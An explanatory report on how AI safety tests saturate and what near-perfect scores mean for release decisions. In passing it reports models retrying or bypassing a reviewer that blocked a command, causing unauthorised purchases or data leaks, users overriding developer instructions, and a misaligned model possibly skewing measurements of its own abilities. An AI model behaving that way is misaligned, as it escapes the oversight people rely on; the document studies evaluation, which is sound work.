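# Saturated safety evaluations and the measurement of progress in AI model safety

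## What safety tests measure and how developers use the scores

A safety evaluation is a test that people use to judge how much harm an artificial intelligence (AI) model could cause. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run dozens of these tests before they release a new model, and outside organisations run others. One test may check whether a model can break into a protected program, and another may check whether it notices that a user is thinking of suicide.

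The best models now score close to the maximum on many of these tests. Researchers call such a test saturated, because it no longer distinguishes between the top models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that OpenAI published with its flagship model in September, cites saturation as the reason for retiring two tests of hacking skill and two tests of resistance to hostile instructions. It also describes a harder replacement for an older set of tests of everyday conduct. Whether a near-perfect score is good news depends on what the test measures and what people conclude from it.

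### The parts of an evaluation

CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, divides the design of an evaluation into three decisions: what to measure, how to measure it, and what the results mean. Deciding what to measure mostly means narrowing a broad concern to something testable. Testers can't stage a biological attack to find out whether a chatbot would have helped with it, so they pick an outcome that would matter, such as the model supplying a technically sound laboratory protocol. They then pick something countable that bears on that outcome, such as the share of biology questions the model answers correctly. The resulting score measures the risk only indirectly.

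A safety test consists of the prompts or tasks, the model under test, a grader, and a score. The grader is the person, rule or second model that decides whether each response counts as a failure, and the score adds up those decisions.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot will help one person get into another person's accounts. She writes four requests and sends each one five times, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. She fails any reply that contains help the person asking could use.

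| Request | What the five replies contain | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Write a message that looks as if my neighbour's bank sent it and asks for her password | Five refusals | 0 |
| Guess my ex-partner's security answers from his public posts | Four refusals, one list of guesses | 1 |
| Tell me how to read my flatmate's private messages | Five refusals | 0 |
| Get me past the login code on my sister's account while she is asleep | Four plain refusals, one refusal that mentions where such codes usually arrive | 0 or 1 |

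The last reply is hard to classify. If the tester counts it as a pass, the chatbot has failed one of twenty trials, so its score is 95% and its failure rate (the share of trials in which the model does what the test counts as unsafe) is 5%. If she counts it as a failure, the score falls to 90% and the failure rate doubles to 10%, even though the chatbot's replies are the same.

In practice, the grader depends on the type of test. For a hacking task, it can be a short program that checks whether the model has retrieved a hidden string. For multiple-choice questions, it is an answer key, and for conversations, it is often another language model that applies a written policy.

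Tests also differ in what they count as "the model." OpenAI runs its tests of difficult conversations without the product's filters and monitors, because it wants the model's own behavior to meet the standard. The scores in Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2*, come from the model with its safeguards switched on unless otherwise noted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of a single model with different levels of safeguards, so a biology test could give quite different results for the two.

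### Capability, behaviour and safeguard tests

The chatbot in the example was given a behaviour test, which measures whether a model acts well when it could act badly. The tester could have investigated the same worry with a capability test, which measures whether a model can do something dangerous. For example, she could have recruited ten volunteers, given the model their public posts, and counted how many of their security answers it guessed. Or she could have used a safeguard test, which measures whether a model and its filters withstand deliberate attempts to misuse them. She might have hired someone to reword the four requests, with excuses and disguises, until the chatbot complied, and counted the attempts that failed.

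Nine correct guesses out of ten would be a warning, while nineteen good replies or nineteen failed attacks out of twenty would be meant to reassure.

GPT-6 Astra took tests of all these kinds. ExploitBench, a capability test, consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed it, and must turn the flaw into a working attack. An automatic grader checks off up to 16 stages, the last of which is being able to run any code the attacker chooses. The model gets five attempts, and a single attempt that reaches the last stage earns full marks. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, though OpenAI suspects that the model's exposure to old vulnerabilities inflated the figure. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the score as an achievement beside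 results in mathematics and abstract reasoning, while the system card includes it in the evidence that the model has become dangerous enough to need the company's strictest protections.

In one of the behaviour tests, the model is working on an office task, and a second model that reviews its commands has just blocked one as unsafe. The model being tested passes if it stops or looks for a safer way, and fails if it retries nearly the same command or bypasses the reviewer. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI adds that having no failures on this test does not establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere. In one of the safeguard tests, users try to override the instructions of the developer who set the model up, and Astra resisted 99.99% of the time.

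Tests score repeated attempts differently depending on what the tester wants to know. ExploitBench counts the best of a model's five tries, because one working exploit is enough to show that the model has the ability. In OpenAI's test against persistent attackers, a model that faces *n* attacks succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, since a single failure reveals a vulnerability. Both rules score the model on its most dangerous result.

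Refusing a harmful request counts as a pass in a behaviour test, but it makes the result of a capability test harder to interpret, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it correctly. OpenAI has a set of 60 multiple-choice questions, written with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, on the hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra answered 63.33% of them correctly. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct to get a cautious upper bound, the score rose to 90.00%. The experts' consensus answers had scored 80%, so whether Astra scored above or below the experts depended entirely on how OpenAI counted refusals.

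Testers can also measure capability with an uplift trial, which CSET describes as comparing how well people complete a task with and without access to a model. Such a trial comes closer to the real concern than a quiz does, but differences in participants' skill, or even mood, make its results harder to compare with those of other trials.

### From a score to a release

Developers publish a system card with a new model to report what they tested and what they found. The largest companies' cards tie some tests to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict a model. In an early version of this idea, Anthropic committed to publishing a list of "Red Line Capabilities", abilities that would make a model too risky to store or deploy under its existing precautions, and to testing for them.

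OpenAI's thresholds have two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It reaches Critical when it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical when it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or when it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

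No formula converts scores into these levels. OpenAI gives many of its tests an "indicative threshold", often based on the performance of human experts. On 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, 36 experts averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, its estimate of the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.78%. It passed the threshold on three of the four tests for High, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. OpenAI says thresholds for Critical are difficult to choose for most tests, and it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. In cybersecurity, the company also ran supervised trials in which experts watched the model but gave it no ideas. Astra built a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours, then needed 12 more to adapt it to the official release. OpenAI judged from the benchmarks and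 trials together that Astra had reached Critical.

OpenAI could still release the model after it crossed the threshold, but had to show that its protections were adequate. Before the launch, the company announced stronger safeguards and said that it would limit access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Its Safety Advisory Group then used an internal report on the safeguards to make a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership made the final decision. GPT-6.2 Astra followed eleven weeks later. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its capability tests by the threshold that each one informs, and the company rated the new model High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research itself. It was the first model OpenAI had released to the public to reach that level.

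A bad score can also lead a developer to fix a model before release. SecureBio received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a variant with the outer filters switched off rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening, unlike earlier pre-release models tested in the same way. OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request, and released the model on 17 November. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the update restored an inner layer of protection whose weakness the outer filters had made up for.

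Developers usually compare a model's results on behaviour tests with those of the previous model. In simulated office work without instructions on when to ask for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of trials, and Astra did so in 3.4%. Absolute figures like these are hard to interpret. OpenAI built its benchmark of difficult conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. It also warns against comparing scores across system cards, because policies, graders and datasets change between them.

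Anthropic also assesses new models by comparing them with earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model shows no new worrying traits and is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions) Anthropic had rated very low. Anthropic had in turn described misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. Small differences can add up over a chain of such comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

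OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like its predecessor on most alignment tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) took the similar scores as a sign of lost ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time and the challenge to grow.

### Two arguments for release

Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* said that AI companies had relied on a simple argument: if a model cannot do a dangerous thing even when testers try hard to draw the ability out, nobody can use it to do that thing, so it is safe to release. The article warned that this argument might soon no longer hold.

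For hacking, OpenAI can no longer make this argument about its best models. Once a model can do the damage, the case for releasing it has to depend on behaviour and safeguards. The argument is then that the model is safe to use because it acts well in nearly every trial. A near-perfect score supports that conclusion only if four premises all hold, and later sections examine each of them.

1. The remaining failure rate is small enough for the scale of use. A score of 99.9% leaves one failure in a thousand trials, and the premise is that failures at this rate, across everything that people ask of the model, add up to a tolerable amount of harm.
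2. The score measures the property it names. If developers present a test as a test of honesty, a model that scores higher on it must be more honest.
3. The result holds against people trying to break the model. Some users will search for the wording that works, and the model must keep behaving well when they do.
4. The model behaves the same when nobody is testing it. Its conduct in the trials must be a fair sample of its conduct in use, even if it can tell the two apart.

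## What saturation means and how to detect it

Researchers were worrying about saturated tests before ChatGPT was released. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in image and language processing. A benchmark is a fixed test with standard scoring, used to compare models. The team took 1,079 curves showing how the record on a benchmark changed over time and sorted them by shape. Of these, 460 climbed steadily, 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed flat before jumping.

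The record score on a benchmark can stop rising because the technology has stalled, because researchers have lost interest in the benchmark, or because models have reached the highest score it allows. Only the last is saturation, and you can't tell which has happened from the shape of the curve. Ott and colleagues offered no numerical rule for deciding.

### A tie near the ceiling

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores both fail to separate the top models reliably and approach the benchmark's ceiling. If the top models tie well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) point out that stagnation can end when someone builds a better kind of model, and they cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example.

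The definition of saturation does not require models to match human performance, because many benchmarks have no trustworthy human score, and models that all outperform people can still differ from one another. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored far above the human experts on SecureBio's virology questions, but a better model could still score higher.

One perfect score also doesn't make a test saturated. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so its successors can't score higher, but if the next four models scored between 40% and 80%, the test would still rank them. Saturation is defined for a group of leading models at a particular time, so a test can be saturated for this year's best models and still be useful for weaker ones.

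### Why the ceiling can lie below 100%

To judge whether scores are near the ceiling, a tester has to know where the ceiling is. It is often below 100% because answer keys contain mistakes.

RVL-CDIP is a collection of scanned documents that models sort into categories. The audit *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) estimates that about 10.5% of its labels are wrong. If the test labels have the same error rate, a model that put every page in its correct category would score about 89.5%, but models have scored as high as 98.8%.

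Some arithmetic shows what that score implies. Let *e* be the share of wrong labels, *a* the model's accuracy on correctly labelled pages, and *m* the share of wrong labels that the model reproduces. Then

score = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *m*

With *e* = 0.105 and a score of 0.988, *m* is 0.89 even if the model classifies every correctly labelled page correctly, so it must have repeated nearly nine in ten of the labelling mistakes. The audit suggests how a model could do that. About 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data, so a model can recall the label it saw there, right or wrong. Most documents also carry an identification code added during a lawsuit, and a program using only these codes was 69% accurate.

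Headroom is the distance between current scores and the highest valid score on a test. On RVL-CDIP, the record is about nine points above the highest valid score, and gains beyond that limit measure agreement with a faulty answer key.

Benchmarks for language models have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) looked for mislabelled and badly written questions in fifteen benchmarks. In several of them, including GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, the share of bad questions was larger than the error rates reported for leading models. That count is a minimum, because the search missed any bad question on which every model's answer matched the key. Errors can also cluster in particular subjects. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) cites a study in which 14 experts checked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.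 They estimated that 6.49% of the questions were faulty overall, but 57% in one subject.

Wrong labels can also hide progress when scores are low. The best model in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) scored 42.5% on a sample of 598 images from ImageNet-Hard, a difficult picture-recognition test. Two judges then marked the images whose labels they thought were wrong. When the researchers accepted the judges' answer as well as the original one, the score rose to 53.0%. Accepting extra answers can only raise a score, but the models' errors are further evidence that wrong labels lowered the scores. The five best models made 31% to 37% of their errors on images that the judges had called mislabelled. Automatic graders can cause a similar problem. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many frequently failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, had checks that rejected working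 solutions.

Other questions have no single right answer, so correcting the key doesn't help. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found items with duplicate options, answers that depend on convention, and pairs of replies too similar to rank. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives a mathematical account of the limit that ambiguity sets. If *X* is the question and *Y* the target answer, the "reliability ceiling" is

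*R\** = *I*(*X*; *Y*) / *H*(*Y*)

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone reads the question, and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the part of that uncertainty which the question removes. A model that sees only the question can't supply information that the question lacks, so no model of any size can beat this ceiling. Majumdar divides the shortfall into a part that more context would remove and a part that comes down to taste.

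Behaviour tests have shortfalls of both kinds. Whether a chatbot should help someone get into a relative's account may depend on a fact the request leaves out, such as whether the relative is in hospital and asked for the help. The borderline refusal about login codes passes under a looser grading policy but fails under a stricter one, so a model that always answers that way will lose marks under the stricter policy, however well its developers train it to follow the looser one.

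### Calculating the saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues use a saturation index, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how closely the top models are tied. Anyone can calculate it from a public leaderboard, using the number of questions *n*, the best score *s₁* and the fifth-best score *s₅*. They stop at the fifth score because most leaderboards in their sample list only five to seven recent strong models.

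The calculation has four steps.

1. Replace the number of questions with a smaller "effective" number, *N* = *n^α*. The exponent *α* lies between 0 and 1, and the default is 0.5, which makes *N* the square root of *n*.
2. Estimate how far the gap between the two scores could move by chance. A pass-or-fail answer from a model with pass rate *s* has variance *s*(1 − *s*), and averaging over *N* questions divides the variance by *N*. Adding the variances of the two models and taking the square root gives the standard error of the gap: SE = √[(*s₁*(1 − *s₁*) + *s₅*(1 − *s₅*)) / *N*].
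3. Divide the gap by its standard error: *R* = (*s₁* − *s₅*) / SE.
4. Convert the result into an index: *S* = exp(−*R*²).

If the models have identical scores, *R* is 0 and *S* is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, *S* falls towards 0. On the paper's scale, an *S* of 0.9 or above is very high, 0.7 to 0.9 is high, 0.3 to 0.7 is moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 is low, and below 0.01 is very low.

For example, the best model might score 95% on a test with 10,000 questions, and the fifth-best 93%. With *α* = 0.5, *N* is 100. The variances are 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.0651, which add up to 0.1126. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0336. So *R* = 0.02 / 0.0336 = 0.60, and *S* = exp(−0.355) = 0.70, just inside the high band.

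If *α* is 1 instead, all 10,000 questions count. The standard error shrinks to 0.0034, *R* rises to 5.96, and *S* drops to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. The test goes from highly saturated to not saturated at all, even though the scores haven't changed.

Ordinary statistics would support the second answer. The better model got 200 more questions right, and luck in the choice of questions is very unlikely to produce a lead that large. Even with *α* = 1, the formula overstates the noise because it treats the two scores as independent. Both models answer the same questions, so they share some of their luck, and a question-by-question comparison would usually detect smaller differences.

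Akhtar and colleagues chose *α* = 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with *α* = 1 the largest would look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. Another argument for discounting *n* is that leaderboards contain noise that more questions don't remove, such as differences in prompts and graders. But 0.5 is a compromise, not an estimate of that noise.

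They also tested how much the choice matters. Ranking the 60 benchmarks by *S* gives much the same order with *α* = 0.5 as with *α* = 1 (rank correlation 0.92), but only 11 of them (18.3%) stay in the same band. Raising *α* can only lower the index, so the other 49 must be at least one band lower with *α* = 1. Using the third-best model instead of the fifth also gives a rank correlation of 0.92, and 48.3% of the benchmarks keep their band.

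The paper works through five benchmarks in detail. The last column below applies the same formula to its figures with *α* = 1.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | *S*, *α* = 0.5 | *S*, *α* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | Regularly updated questions on many subjects | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 | Mathematics problems | 500 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
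| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 1,000 | 3.90 | 0.77 | 0.0002 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common falsehoods | 817 | 6.70 | 0.55 | under 0.0001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions in many fields | 2,500 | 11.40 | 0.22 | under 0.0001 |

The order is the same in both columns, which is the stability the paper reports. The paper also notes that most changes of band are to a neighbouring one, but Math-500 and LiveCodeBench each fall three bands and TruthfulQA falls two. The index is therefore a reasonable way to compare how saturated benchmarks are, but a poor way to count how many are saturated.

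The bands also fit poorly with the paper's own test for a tie. Akhtar and colleagues count the top models as statistically similar if the gap is no more than 1.96 standard errors, the usual 95% threshold. A gap of exactly that size gives an *S* of about 0.02, which is in the low band. The leaders on Humanity's Last Exam were tied by that rule, since their *R* was 1.23, yet the paper describes the benchmark as still separating models well. The description is more believable, since an 11-point gap on 2,500 questions looks like noise only because the default setting counts them as 50.

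### What the index leaves out

The formula measures how closely the top scores cluster, not how near they are to a ceiling, so the paper counts a close tie at any level as "high saturation." Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, which puts the leading model at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench has the highest index of the five benchmarks even though its top scores are only about 79%, and the paper describes it as stagnated.

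If the gap between scores stays the same, the index falls as the scores approach 100%. On a test with 10,000 questions and *α* = 0.5, scores of 51% and 49% give an *S* of 0.92, while 99% and 97% give 0.36. The index falls because scores vary less by chance when nearly every answer is a pass. This behavior suits safety tests fairly well, since a model that scores 97% fails three times as often as one that scores 99%.

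Majumdar plotted the index against the best score on each benchmark, which restores some of the missing information. The mathematics benchmarks with a high index all had near-perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks also had a high index, but their best scores were well below the maximum, as were those on Natural Questions and QuAC, two question-answering sets with more ambiguous items. Majumdar interprets these low plateaus as signs that ambiguity limits the achievable score. They may be, but a stagnated benchmark would look the same on the plot. Only an audit of the questions or a better model could distinguish the two.

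Other measures handle the two conditions differently. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) scores how well a benchmark distinguishes models and how much headroom remains separately, then combines both scores with a measure of how widely people use the benchmark. *Benchmark^2* (2026) divides the spread of the scores by their average, then multiplies the result by the square root of the share of model pairs that differ by more than two points. A fixed two-point threshold makes sense for a quiz but not for a behaviour test, where it would treat 99.9% and 99.0% as practically equal even though the second model fails ten times as often.

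### What the study of sixty benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues listed the 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only tests with public documentation, a clear scoring method and an up-to-date leaderboard, and generally required a benchmark to appear in at least five reports. They then added others from highly cited papers and targeted searches, to fill gaps such as multilingual tests. Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of the final 60 benchmarks.

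The index was high or very high for 29 of the benchmarks, and very high for 14. These counts use *α* = 0.5 and would be lower with a larger *α*. They also include stagnated benchmarks, so "nearly half are saturated" overstates how many have reached a ceiling.

Age had one of the most consistent effects on saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This difference is not statistically significant on its own, but age remained one of the two best predictors when the team modelled all the properties together. The team suggests that developers keep optimising against a fixed target until the scores converge. Older tests were also written for weaker models, which would produce the same pattern without that optimisation.

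The other strong predictor was size, with benchmarks that had more questions scoring lower on the index. Part of this result comes from the formula. If the scores stay at 95% and 93%, *S* is 0.97 for a test with 100 questions, 0.70 for one with 10,000, and 0.03 for one with a million. The advice to build larger tests is sound, because more questions let a tester detect smaller differences. But the finding doesn't show that models take longer to converge on large tests.

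Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. But the groups were small, and the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average. In an earlier copy of the paper, Akhtar and colleagues list 24 expert-written, 18 crowdsourced, 13 partly automatic and 5 fully synthetic benchmarks. Expert authorship also doesn't prevent saturation for long. They name ARC-AGI among the expert-written benchmarks that had resisted saturation, but in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on its second version, according to ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark.

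Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference to saturation. Many evaluators rely on secrecy to stop models from learning the answers in training, and Akhtar and Reuel list the idea that it protects benchmarks among the myths that the study refutes. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to support that conclusion. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the true saturation rate among private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%, so secrecy could help a great deal or do harm. The classification was also uncertain, since the earlier copy of the paper counts eight private benchmarks.

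The study found no reliable effect for several other properties. Tests with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant to saturation, but they were also younger. The 40 benchmarks with documented faults, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, were more saturated than the 20 without, but they were also older (51.5 months on average, compared with 30.9), so age may explain the difference.

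### How far the findings apply to safety tests

Only one of the 60 benchmarks, AIR-Bench, is a dedicated safety test. Its risk categories come from regulations and policies. TruthfulQA also bears on safety because it tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. Its index of 0.55 put it in the moderate band. Two tests are too few to estimate how often safety evaluations saturate or to tell whether age and expert authorship affect them in the same way.

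The selection rules also exclude most of the tests that developers use to decide on a release. OpenAI's benchmark of difficult conversations, for instance, has no public leaderboard with five rival models. System cards usually compare a new model with its predecessors. A tie in that comparison shows that the company's scores have stopped changing, but it doesn't show whether the test could distinguish the company's models from a competitor's.

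The definition carries over more easily than the formula, which assumes that a score is a simple average over fixed questions. Akhtar and colleagues warn that scores from AI judges, and scores that count a task as passed if any of several attempts succeeds, need their own error estimates. This warning applies to many behaviour tests and to ExploitBench. When failures are very rare, the formula's standard error also becomes unreliable, and testers need confidence bounds designed for rare events.

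*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers examined the four datasets in HELM Safety, a public suite of safety tests, that check whether a model refuses harmful requests. Two AI judges had graded every reply, and the researchers counted a pass only when both gave full marks. On three of the datasets (SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest), the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item. On the fourth, HarmBench, the average was 67%. These averages cover all the models in the suite, not only the top five, so the three datasets hardly separate even the weaker models from the stronger ones. Stewart and colleagues caution that the same datasets might still work for a weaker group of models.

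Saturation alone doesn't show whether models have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues regard it as neutral, since a tie near the ceiling may mean that models can now do what a valid test asks, or only that a poor test's questions have become too easy to expose the remaining weaknesses. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, likewise concludes that saturation doesn't prove a test invalid, though it weakens any inference from small differences in score. Akhtar and Reuel consider a saturated benchmark with known validity problems the worst case, because people may wrongly think the question is settled.

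A pass rate of 93% on a refusal test could mean that developers have taught their models to refuse harmful requests in general, or that the test's requests are so blunt that nearly any trained model recognises them. The lower score on HarmBench suggests that models' refusals are less general than the three saturated datasets make them look. That comparison needs care, however, because 100 of the 398 HarmBench items in the analysis ask for copyrighted text, and a model may reproduce a song lyric for reasons that have little to do with how it treats a request for a weapon.

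## When dangerous-capability tests can no longer rule out danger

A developer can argue that a model is safe to release because it can't do anything dangerous, but this argument depends on the model failing dangerous-capability tests. By early 2026, the best models were passing most of those tests.

### The rule-out argument

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

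1. The test is easier than the harm, so any model that could do the harm would also pass the test.
2. The testers got the model to perform as well as it can.
3. The model failed the test.
4. Therefore the model cannot do the harm.

One worry is that a model could coach a small team through making a dangerous virus. Such a model would have to answer questions about ordinary laboratory virology correctly, so testers ask it those questions. If it gets them wrong even after testers have made a serious effort to help it answer correctly, nobody needs to run a more dangerous experiment.

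Getting a model to perform at its best takes work. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it tried several versions saved during training, including some without safety training. It gave them search and specialist software, and reported the highest score any version reached on each biology test. Even so, a score can depend heavily on the software around the model. On a task that involved speeding up low-level code, Opus 4.6's best result was 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard tools and 427 times faster with an experimental set. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speed-up represents about 40 hours of expert work, so testers with only the standard tools would have placed the model below that mark.

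A model that passes one of these tests may still be unable to do the harm, because the testers deliberately chose an easier task. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 notes that a pass means only that the test can no longer rule the ability out. Anthropic therefore distinguishes these "rule-out" evaluations from "rule-in" evaluations, which set a higher bar and are meant to show that a model has crossed a threshold.

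Some invented numbers show how a test loses its value. Suppose evaluators estimate a 5% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability would pass the test 98% of the time, and a model without it 10%. If the model fails, the chance drops to about 0.1%, and if it passes, the chance rises to 34%. A year later, models have improved so much overall that 95% of those without the dangerous ability also pass. A pass now raises the estimate only from 5% to 5.1%. The starting estimate should probably be higher by then, since the new model is better at everything else, but the test doesn't help determine how much higher.

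A dangerous-capability test can stop ruling out danger long before scores approach the ceiling. Anthropic calls a test saturated once models score too high for it to rule an ability out. It applied the word to a suite of research tasks on which Opus 4.6 scored 0.61, just above the threshold of 0.60 that Anthropic had set. It also counted CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, as saturated at 66%. Both tests still had room for higher scores and could have ranked later models.

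### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to capability thresholds, required the company to determine before release whether Opus 4.6 could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme and whether it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company had built automated tests to rule out both capabilities, but the model passed most of them.

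| Area | Test | Bar | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Six computational tasks on analysing and engineering pathogens | Lower bounds set with outside partners | Above the bound on all six, a first for Anthropic |
| Biology | BioMysteryBench, general computational biology | Human experts' score | Above it |
| AI research | Speeding up low-level code | 100 times faster | 190 times (427 with experimental tools) |
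| AI research | Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| AI research | Second suite of research tasks | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| AI research | Time-series forecasting, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 |
| AI research | Writing a compiler, complex cases | 90% | 65.8% |

Opus 4.6 solved nearly every challenge in Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, when given 30 attempts at each. The policy set no threshold for hacking, so no formal decision depended on these scores. But Anthropic said that it could no longer use its benchmarks to track progress in hacking ability, and that its staff had seen abilities they had expected to appear later. The company also added new ways to detect misuse.

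The last two rows of the table are failures. Opus 4.6 also fell just short on 45 difficult programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, solving 21.24 on average against a threshold of 22.5. That threshold marks an earlier checkpoint, well below the automation of a researcher's job. If Anthropic had trusted the premise that each test is easier than the ability it stands in for, it could have used any one of these failures to rule out that ability, but it didn't. A model might well do most of a junior researcher's work without being able to write that compiler, and some of the programming failures may come from SWE-bench Verified's faulty checks.

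Anthropic's engineers, short of time, used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such a role to influence measurements of its own abilities, but judged the risk small because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in Opus 4.6.

Once the automated tests could no longer rule out danger, the biology decision was based on experiments with people and on expert opinion. The decision about AI research was based mainly on a survey of staff.

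### The survey of sixteen staff

Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more alarming answers. It reported that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The system card gives the final result as none of the 16.

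The employees also estimated that the model made them 30% to 700% more productive, with a median estimate of 100%.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the survey that spring. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the survey provides little evidence about the level of risk. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1%. Employees read at the start of the survey that it was a main input into the safety decision, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR also learned that one of the five employees had never directly said that the model fell short, so Anthropic's published summary was inaccurate. METR expected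 the company to correct it.

Anthropic checked for misunderstandings only in the answers that implied more risk, so the follow-up could only make the result more reassuring. Some of the 11 reassuring answers may have rested on misunderstandings too. METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that anyone applied strong pressure.

Sixteen people is also a very small group. Even if they had been a random sample of staff and all had said no, up to 17% of all staff could still have thought the model capable (the upper 95% confidence bound). A bigger sample would lower that figure, but it wouldn't show whether people can judge a model's capability at all. METR's randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity left it sceptical of people's estimates of the effect on their own work. It was even more sceptical of guesses about what a model people barely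 knew could do with better tools.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic could release the model under its existing protections, but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down. He added that every other developer's system was worse.

Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance with its policy wouldn't depend on a disputed judgement of ability. In the report for Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues that the risk of the model taking harmful actions on its own is very low but not negligible. Writing the report meets the requirements for the higher threshold without settling whether the model has crossed it. It also makes the assessment depend more on how the model behaves and whether the company would catch it misbehaving.

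### METR's task suite

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, although it found the company's evidence inadequate. METR relied partly on its own measurements of the model, which were also starting to saturate.

METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Skilled people attempt a set of mostly programming tasks, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

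P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *β* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon is a better guide than a percentage score because it keeps its meaning when METR adds longer tasks.

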